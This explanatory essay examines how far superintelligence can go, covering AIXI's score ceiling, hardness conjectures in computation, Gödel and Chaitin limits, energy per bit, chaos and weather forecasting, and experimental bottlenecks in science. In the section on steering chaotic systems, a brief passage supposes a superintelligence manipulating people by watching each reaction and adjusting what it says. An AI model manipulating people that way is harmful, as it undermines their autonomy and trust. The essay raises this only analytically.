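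Suppose one environment has a 3-bit program and produces random signals, each with probability one half. Another has a 5-bit program and produces one fixed sequence. AIXI initially treats the first as four times as likely as the second. If ten signals in a row match the fixed sequence, the first environment's weight falls by a factor of 1,024, and the second becomes 256 times as likely as the first.

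AIXI earns the most reward on average, but not in every environment. No computer can run it exactly, because finding the shortest program for given data would require a way to tell whether any given program will ever stop, and Turing proved that no program can do this. According to Genewein and colleagues, real programs can approach AIXI from below as they get more computation, but brute-force versions need very rapidly increasing amounts of computation to keep improving steadily.

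A simplified example, with one environment for each program length (1 bit, 2 bits, 3 bits and so on), shows why the gains must shrink. An agent that mastered the first ten environments and failed everywhere else would score 0.999. Mastering the next ten would add less than 0.001, and the ten after that less than a millionth. The real score includes many environments of each length, so the gains fall off more slowly, but they can never add up to more than 1.

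This ceiling depends partly on the scale used to measure intelligence. In the example, the number of environments the agent has mastered grows without limit as its score approaches 1. Whether that counts as unlimited growth in intelligence depends on how much the complicated environments matter. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to work in our world.

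### Solomonoff's limit on prediction errors

AIXI predicts its observations by a method that Solomonoff invented, which combines the predictions of all programs and gives shorter ones more weight. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, gives the limit on its errors. If *H* is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities, then

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2/2)*H* ≈ 0.35*H*.

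The error at each step is the difference between the predicted and true probability that the next bit will be 1. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the squared errors add up to at most 347 on average, however long the data continue. The predictor can therefore be wrong by 0.1 or more at most about 35,000 times on average, even over a trillion bits. After that, better software could hardly improve the predictions for this source. Coin tosses remain unpredictable, because the bound only limits how far the predictions are from the true probabilities.

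Predictions of any single source can therefore improve only up to a limit, although a machine that keeps receiving data from new sources always has new errors to remove. The bound also doesn't account for how long the predictions take to compute. Özkural considers a search that tries programs until it finds the right one, giving shorter ones more time. The search time is proportional to 2^*H*. Lloyd estimates that the universe has performed 10^120 operations so far. With that many operations, the search is certain to succeed only if the program is shorter than about 400 bits, the length of a 50-letter sentence in ordinary computer text.

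Learning in stages can avoid most of this work. If a 400-bit program consists of ten 40-bit parts, and the machine can recognise each part when it finds it, the search takes about 2 × 10^13 steps instead of 5 × 10^120. Özkural therefore considers such incremental learning essential.

### What a doubling of computation buys

In an exhaustive search, each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, so each doubling of computing power adds only one bit to the largest problem the machine can solve. A computer a billion times as fast can handle about 30 more bits.

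A better algorithm can be worth far more than that. The standard test case is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list. Each condition involves at most three variables, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) compares exhaustive search, which takes 2^*n* steps, with a 1985 algorithm that takes about 1.618^*n*. The table leaves out constant factors and adds two faster rates that no known 3-SAT algorithm achieves.

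| Steps needed for *n* variables | Largest problem with 10^120 operations | With a billion times more |
|---|---|---|
| 2^*n* | 398 | 428 |
| 1.618^*n* | 574 | 617 |
| 2^√*n* | 159,000 | 184,000 |
| *n*³ | 10^40 | 10^43 |

Switching to the 1985 algorithm adds 176 variables, nearly six times as many as a billionfold increase in speed.

Genewein and colleagues point out that simply adding computing power to brute-force search fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so a program that follows every line and examines 10^12 positions can search about eight moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that can't affect the choice, can at best double that depth. Without pruning, the program would need a computer about a trillion times as fast to search that far.

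### The hardness conjectures that fell in 2026

Computer scientists have proved few problems to be hard, so much of what they believe about the limits of algorithms depends on conjectures. One of the most important is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is a constant greater than zero. If this is true, each doubling of computation adds at most a fixed number of variables to the largest 3-SAT problems that a superintelligence can be sure of solving, whatever software it runs.

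AI systems disproved the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. OpenAI announced a proof by one of its models in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic released another. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm runs in time 2 to the power *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), up to a constant factor in the exponent. This exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n* as *n* grows. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since published an elementary 18-page proof.

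The discovery has no practical effect on 3-SAT so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. An input that large could never be stored, because 2^131071 has more than 39,000 digits and the region inside our cosmic horizon could hold only about 4 × 10^122 bits. The algorithm also gives no faster way to find the shortest route through a list of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

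Two other conjectures were disproved at about the same time, by tiny margins. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a way to check whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero in *n*^1.9992 steps. Experts had believed that nothing much better than *n*² was possible. For a list of a trillion numbers, this saves about 2 per cent of the steps, ignoring constant factors. Anthropic also reduced the time for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from *n*³ to *n*^2.9995.

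Bill Gasarch, who wrote that post, suggests replacing the Exponential Time Hypothesis with the weaker hypothesis that, for some *c* between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^*c*) steps. The third row of the table shows the case *c* = ½. Each doubling of computation would add slightly more variables than the one before, but a billionfold increase would enlarge the largest solvable problem by only about 16 per cent.

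The largest open question is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. "Quick" here means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, as in the table's last row. It was still open on 3 December 2026, when Lance Fortnow wrote about it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Fortnow believes some such problems cannot be solved quickly, but adds that the practical answer could differ from the mathematical one. An algorithm that is quick in this sense might still be too slow to use, and if none exists, programs might still do well on the cases people care about.

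In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) also expects P and NP to differ. His confidence fell from 97 to 95 per cent after the Exponential Time Hypothesis failed, then rose to 96 per cent in November, when AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI proved a related conjecture called VP ≠ VNP. The proofs show that calculating the permanent, a number derived from a square table, using only addition and multiplication takes more steps than any fixed power of the table's width. No future algorithm of this kind can use fewer steps than that minimum, however intelligent its designer. Most hard problems have no comparable proof, so they don't yet give a firm limit on what better software could do.

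### Faster minds and finite software

Software can't improve forever on fixed hardware. A machine with *N* bits of memory can start in only 2^*N* states, each containing a program and its data. For any measure of intelligence, at least one of these states gives the best score the machine can get. Once the machine has found such a state, only new hardware can raise the score.

Counting the possible programs proves that a ceiling exists but doesn't show where it is. A gigabyte can hold any of 2^8,000,000,000 combinations of program and data, far too many to test. The count therefore can't confirm Forethought's estimate that software could become about a trillion times more efficient.

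Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes faster thinking from better thinking. In his scenario, a society of digital minds lives in a simulated world. If the computer runs twice as fast, the minds and their world speed up together, so the inhabitants notice no difference within it, while people outside see everything happen twice as fast. As Genewein and colleagues describe the scenario, inhabitants whose world kept speeding up might notice only that the physical world outside was slowing down. They would be thinking much faster without having become any more intelligent.

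Speed can add to intelligence if a mind uses the extra time to think longer before it acts. A chess program does this when it searches more positions per move. The gain depends on the algorithm, as the table for 3-SAT shows. No mind can exceed AIXI's universal score, however long it thinks.

### Do improvements get harder to find?

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), revived Good's argument and identified the assumption it needs, which is that each increase in intelligence leads to at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10 per cent improvement in the designer always produces a successor that is at least 10 per cent better, the improvements compound. Chalmers thought the effect might be even stronger, since Turing was only modestly more able than an average person, yet he invented the computer while the average person invents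 nothing important. He accepted that physics or computation might limit intelligence, but doubted that humans are anywhere near that limit.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad also points to fields such as chess and weather forecasting, where exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance.

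The chess evidence is weaker than it looks, because the logarithmic Elo scale makes exponential progress look linear. The same difficulty arises with language models, whose performance often follows an approximate power law in computing power, according to Genewein and colleagues. In OpenAI's 2020 measurements, a model's prediction error fell roughly as the 0.05 power of computation, so halving it would take about a million times as much computing. Yet the models of 2020 often failed to multiply three-digit numbers, and by November 2026 an AI system had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Better training methods account for part of that difference, but a slow fall in prediction error doesn't imply slow progress in everything else.

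Thorstad's case is strongest against accelerating growth. Even if it is right, growth can continue indefinitely at a slowing pace. Suppose a research group of fixed size takes a year to make its first improvement, and each later one takes 10 per cent more work than the last. The group would finish ten improvements in about 16 years and a hundred in about 138,000 years, and would never reach a last one.

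A larger group would help less than one might expect. If the number of researchers grew as the cube of time, like the size of a machine spreading through space, the total work done would grow as the fourth power. Each thousandfold increase in the project's age would then bring only about 290 more improvements. Growth has a ceiling only if the improvements also shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, or run out altogether.

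### Can knowledge run out?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that knowledge can grow without bound. Given enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, and Deutsch thinks something similar is true of understanding. In his view, people are already "universal explainers", so a superintelligence could think faster and remember more, but people could in principle understand anything it could.

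Deutsch expects every solution to raise new problems. He also holds that anything the laws of nature don't forbid can be achieved with the right knowledge, because if some task stayed impossible no matter what anyone knew, that impossibility would itself be a law of nature.

Deutsch's argument leaves out the computation needed to find that knowledge. People might easily understand a theory that fits in 500 bits once they had it, but an exhaustive search for it could take more than 10^150 steps. Deutsch allows that minds differ in speed and memory, and physical limits affect both. If dark energy stays constant, the region inside the cosmological horizon can store only a finite amount of knowledge, however many problems remain unsolved. Deutsch could still be right that knowledge has no natural end, even with a ceiling on universal intelligence, because a machine can keep learning things that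 hardly affect its score.

A superintelligence would never run out of mathematical problems. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and a machine can check its proofs, then some true statement about whole numbers has no proof from those axioms. Mathematicians can add that statement as a new axiom, but the theorem also applies to the enlarged set, so some other true statement will have no proof from it.

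Gregory Chaitin later showed that a finite system of axioms and rules is limited in what it can prove about complexity. The complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If a system's axioms and rules take 10,000 bits to write down, the system can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above a certain limit, which is not far above 10,000 bits. If it could, a program could contain the axioms and rules, go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that puts a string above the limit, and print that string. The program would be only slightly longer than 10,000 bits, so the string would be less complex than the system had proved it to be.

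Almost every string of a million bits has a complexity far above the limit. Fewer than one in a million of these strings has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string, but the system can't prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds the limit. More computation doesn't help, because it only lets the machine find the system's theorems sooner. To prove more, the machine needs new axioms, which take up memory, and it has no general way to check that they are true.

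Chaitin made the same point with a number called Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops. The first *n* bits of Ω would be enough to work out which programs of up to *n* bits ever stop. If *n* is large enough, one of these programs searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and knowing whether it stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture. But a system with *n* bits of axioms can determine at most about *n* bits of Ω. A machine with finite memory can therefore settle only finitely many bits of Ω, even if it runs forever.

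These theorems don't show that the unanswerable questions would matter to anyone. Mathematicians have found some natural examples, such as the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms can neither prove nor disprove. But the same axioms have been enough for most famous problems so far. A machine may always have more mathematics to discover, but what is left may matter less and less to it.

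### Measuring intelligence per joule

Several researchers have tried to relate intelligence directly to energy. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes two measures, both in bits per joule of energy an agent uses. The first is how much the agent learns about the structure of its environment, such as the layout of a maze. The second is how much control its actions give it over what it later senses.

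Takahashi and Hayashi derive a limit on how much an agent can learn per joule. The limit is 1/(*kT* ln 2), or about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule at 300 kelvin, which is also the number of bits a joule can erase at Landauer's limit. The agent can't learn more about its environment than it learns about its data. If its memory has the same entropy at the end of each cycle as at the start, it must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat for each bit it learns about the data.

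The limit assumes that the agent reuses its memory and that the energy needed to prepare blank memory is counted. Takahashi and Hayashi show that free blank memory from outside removes the limit, so a machine that kept receiving matter in a known state could learn more per joule. Their figures also depend on what a test counts as structure, so they recommend using the measures to compare systems on the same test, not as a universal scale.

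Elija Perrier's *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) compares a system's power use with a score for its behaviour, and derives lower limits on energy use from Landauer's principle and the complexity of programs. The result depends on which score is used. If the score has a maximum, as universal intelligence does, efficiency must eventually fall as power increases. Doubling the power of a machine that scores 0.999 out of 1 can add at most 0.001 to its score, so the watts per unit of intelligence almost double.

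In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) objects that none of these approaches directly measures how much useful structure a system has learned. In a small example, one bit determines the right action and another is irrelevant. One program learns the rule, a second memorises all four combinations, and a third remembers only the irrelevant bit. By Djordjevic's count, the first learns one useful bit with 16 erasures, the second learns one with 24, and the third learns none with 16. When Djordjevic varied the number of irrelevant bits from one to four, the first program succeeded in every environment, the second in 54 per cent and the third in none.

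Physics alone can't determine how much intelligence a joule produces because, as Djordjevic accepts, what counts as useful depends on a goal that someone has to specify. Djordjevic also measures intelligence separately from learning efficiency, because a trained system that has stopped learning gains no bits per joule, however intelligent it is.

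## What more intelligence adds to capability

More intelligence lets a machine do more in the world only where the quality of its thinking was the limit. If it lacks a measurement, a material or an experimental result, it has to wait, however well it thinks.

### Google DeepMind's list of limits

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply to any superintelligence.

| Limit | What it means |
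|---|---|
| Physics | Signals can't outrun light, and erasing information releases heat |
| Real time | Some experiments can't be replaced by accurate simulations, so they take as long as nature takes |
| Physical manipulation | Moving matter takes time and energy, and some arrangements of it are impossible in a finite space or with finite energy |
| Observation and control | Measurements have finite precision, so knowledge of the world is always incomplete |
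| Complexity | Some problems take too many steps to solve exactly |
| Logic | Some questions have no proof or program that answers them |

They add that it is hard to tell from this list whether a superintelligence could perform any particular feat, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a whole human brain, or restoring the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity.

The limits on complexity mostly concern exact solutions. Perfect chess would require searching more positions than any computer could examine, so a superintelligence could never prove that its play was perfect. Chess programs still play extremely well by using good approximations. Showing that a feat is out of reach would therefore also require proving that it has no good approximation. Few such proofs exist, and for many problems it may only be possible to learn how good the approximations are by finding and running them.

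Physical limits would also allow a superintelligence to remove the roughly 1.1 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide that the air has gained since before industrialisation. Separating it from the air would take at least about 5 × 10^20 joules, slightly less than humanity uses in a year. The oceans would then release more carbon dioxide, but physics doesn't forbid removing that too. Restoring biodiversity is harder. If a species died out and left no DNA or other detailed record, a superintelligence could breed something similar but couldn't know how closely it matched the original.

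### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Prediction is one ability that does have a provable ceiling in some cases. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, base their argument on chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If an error grows by a factor *g* at each step, an initial error *δ* reaches size *D* after

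*n* = log(*D*/*δ*)/log *g*

steps. Because of the logarithm, every tenfold gain in precision adds the same number of steps to the forecast.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works this out for a ball bouncing between three round disks with a radius of 2 centimetres, set 5 centimetres apart. As in the billiard-ball computer, every bounce off a round surface magnifies small errors. The error in the ball's position is at least 2 × 5/2 = 5 times as large by the time the ball reaches the next disk.

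| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 10^-10 metres, the width of an atom | 11.9 |
| 6 × 10^-18 metres | 22 |

Heninger's limit of 12 predictable bounces for any intelligence is too strict. It assumes that quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at one metre per second, the uncertainty principle alone would allow the precision in the last row, although vibrating atoms in the ball and disks would probably interfere long before that. Even so, that precision, which is more than ten million times finer, adds only about ten bounces.

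Weather forecasts face a similar problem. According to Heninger and Johnson, after about ten days, simulations are less accurate than a guess based on past weather for the same place. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites an estimate that reducing the error in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth of today's level would extend useful forecasts to about 15 days in the middle latitudes. If errors always grew at the same rate, another tenfold reduction would add another five days.

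In turbulent air, measuring finer detail may extend forecasts by less and less. Small eddies change faster than large ones, and an error in the smallest eddies spreads to larger ones in stages. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy an eighth as wide as another changes four times as fast. If an error takes three days to spread to the largest eddies from those an eighth as wide, the stage before takes three quarters of a day, and the one before that takes a quarter as long as that. The total, 3 + ¾ + 3/16 + …, stays under 4 days however small the eddies in which the error began. *Designing turbulence through hierarchies* (2026) attributes this mechanism to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. In simulations of a simplified model, *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024) found that even the random motion of molecules can make the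 largest eddies unpredictable within the time they take to turn over a few times.

Vonich and Hakim doubt that the real atmosphere has such a strict limit. They adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched the weather that had followed. This cut the error at ten days by an average of 86 per cent across 732 starting times in 2020. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

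But this method requires knowing the outcome in advance, and the model's grid is too coarse to include the small eddies in Lorenz's argument. The improved starting conditions helped a second AI model much less, reducing its error by at most 21 per cent. Vonich and Hakim (2026) later got similar improvements by adjusting GraphCast itself instead of the starting conditions, in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from cancelling the model's own mistakes, so the first study doesn't show that anyone could forecast real weather a month ahead.

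A chaotic system can still be predictable in some ways. London's average July rainfall is easy to estimate, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a given day next year. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could find statistical patterns that people have missed, but they add that in some systems even the statistics change unpredictably.

### Steering what nobody can predict

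A machine that can't predict a system may still be able to control it. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, two rods joined end to end, which swings chaotically but stands upright if shaken fast enough. A reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, the copy of the AI Impacts essay on the forum LessWrong, points out in a comment that people also deal with weather by preparing for whatever comes. Pinball experts keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table by catching it with the flippers and aiming it at ramps that return it to them.

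Small pushes can control a chaotic system if they are timed well. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 1999) quotes von Neumann's hope, from around 1950, that people would predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. Freeman Dyson called this a mistake, because he thought a small push to a chaotic system would only produce a different chaotic motion. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke found a way to control such systems, and experiments soon confirmed it. A chaotic system keeps passing close to states that would repeat regularly if nothing disturbed them. The controller waits until the system comes near one of these states by itself, then uses small pushes to keep it there.

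Suppose the system's distance from the desired state triples at every step. Without control, a distance of 0.001 grows to 0.73 in six steps. A controller that measures the distance at 0.001 can apply a push to cancel the 0.003 it would reach at the next step. If the measurement is off by 0.00001, a distance of 0.00003 remains, and the controller corrects that in turn. The same modest precision is enough for as long as the controller keeps working. Predicting the system 100 steps ahead would require an initial measurement about 5 × 10^47 times as precise as the forecast.

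Control also needs little information. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) describes the data-rate theorem, which gives the minimum for simple systems as the sum of the logarithms of all the growth factors above 1. If a system's errors triple at each step in one direction, the minimum is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits per step. With a thousand such directions, it is about 1,600 bits per step. *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* (2020) proves a version of the theorem for chaotic systems.

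It is harder to have sensors and controls in the right places and to act before errors grow too large for the available pushes to correct. Nobody has shown that small pushes can steer a real hurricane. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) criticises earlier studies for comparing a simulated storm with a controlled copy over periods longer than a real storm can be forecast. Outside a simulation, the controller wouldn't know which small push to choose that far ahead, so it would have to plan within the forecast horizon and keep correcting.

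Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos in the brain could make people harder to manipulate, because a superintelligence couldn't always predict their reactions. This would protect people from a plan fixed in advance, but less so from a machine that watches each reaction and adjusts what it says next.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also objects that if chaos ruled out superintelligent planning, it would equally rule out human planning, which plainly works. The disagreement is then about how much useful predictability people have yet to discover, which neither side can measure. Heninger and Johnson themselves expect that many tasks can be done much better than humans do them.

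### Tasks with a ceiling and tasks without one

Some tasks have a best possible result. Computer scientists solved draughts in 2007, showing that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. No future player can do better than a draw against a perfect opponent.

Diagnostic accuracy also has a limit. If a program already diagnoses 99 per cent of patients correctly, a perfect successor can correctly diagnose only one more patient in a hundred. The limit may also be well below 100 per cent. If a patient's test results fit two diseases, with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, the best possible diagnosis is wrong three times in ten. More thought about the same results won't help, but a more intelligent system might invent a test that distinguishes the two diseases. It might also find a treatment that works for both, so that doctors could treat patients without knowing which disease they have.

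A competitor whose rivals keep improving may need ever more ability to keep its lead. On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent scores about 91 per cent on average. If the opponent gains 400 points, the player must also gain 400 to keep that score. Chess must have a ceiling, since perfect play exists, but rivals in codebreaking or war can keep inventing new problems for each other. Each side can then keep gaining an advantage from more intelligence without limit, though neither may end up better off if both improve.

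There will always be more theorems to prove, for the reasons Gödel gave, and large projects can always be made larger. An array of telescopes as wide as the Earth's orbit, working as a single instrument, could in principle show details about 8 centimetres across on a planet of the nearest star to the Sun, and one twice as wide could show details half that size. Once the design works, these gains come mainly from adding matter rather than intelligence.

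### Ideas that wait for experiments

AI is already producing ideas faster than laboratories can test them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. But 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

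Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Results are also easier to check in some fields than in others. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but to check a prediction about a protein, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system. The biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories are so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

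A laboratory that can test 100 ideas a year may do better choosing them from 10,000 than from 200, provided it can tell which are promising, so a growing backlog of untested ideas doesn't mean that science is slowing down. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI can also use earlier results to improve the design of the next experiment. People still make many of the choices, however. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) reports that when researchers tested Google's Co-Scientist, an AI system that proposes biomedical hypotheses, experts decided which proposals got laboratory time.

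Faster thinking alone can speed up a project only to a limit, because experiments still take time. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report that 98 per cent of the scientists they surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they warn that gains in some tasks may matter little if others remain bottlenecks. If a project takes eight months of thinking and four months of experiments, infinitely fast thinking would cut it from twelve months to four. To finish sooner, the machine would have to run fewer experiments or run them faster.

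Genewein and colleagues point out that a company could run 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by reassigning computers from other work. It couldn't get 20 times as many laboratories that quickly. The shortage of laboratories would matter even more if AI systems can only recombine concepts that people have already formed, a limit they call the abstraction barrier. They doubt, for example, that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. A machine with this limit would have to develop new concepts by observing the world, so slow experiments could hold back its intelligence as well as its capability.

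### What more matter can speed up

Unlimited matter helps most when experiments don't depend on one another. If testing a drug takes a week, one laboratory needs about 192 years to test 10,000 drugs, but 10,000 laboratories need a week.

Extra laboratories can also sometimes shorten a sequence of experiments by running tests in parallel. Suppose researchers want to find the lowest toxic dose of a drug among 1,024 possible doses, and each test takes a week. If they test one dose at a time, they can halve the range each week and finish in 10 weeks. If they test 31 doses at once, they can divide the range into 32 parts each week and finish in two.

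| Tests at the same time | Weeks needed | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

The matter needed to try every path in a search at once rises steeply with the number of steps. If a discovery takes ten steps with 100 options at each, there are 10^20 possible paths, and giving each one a tonne of equipment would take more matter than the Moon contains. Unlimited matter would allow this, but only if the researchers could list the options in advance and no step needed a physical product of the one before, such as a new generation of mice.

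More matter can also shorten the wait for rare events, but not for slow ones. If a machine part breaks at random about once in 1,000 years, a thousand copies will show about one failure a year. But if the part wears out after 20 years, running more copies won't make it wear out sooner. Heat or heavy use may speed up the wear, but engineers then have to check that the damage is the same kind that normal use causes. A superintelligence with unlimited matter could build copies of Earth to test climate policies, but observing a century of effects would still take a century.

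Simulation avoids some of these waits, and a larger computer can run more simulations at once. But someone has to check the simulation against the real system, and Genewein and colleagues doubt that simulations of organisms or complex weather can stay accurate for long.

Construction has the same mix of delays. A computer chip takes about three months to pass through a factory. Ten factories make ten times as many chips, but the first chip of a new design still takes three months. If a factory takes a year to build a copy of itself, and every copy does the same, one factory becomes a million in about 20 years, even with unlimited raw material. Starting with ten factories saves only 3.3 years, while a design that halves the copying time saves ten.
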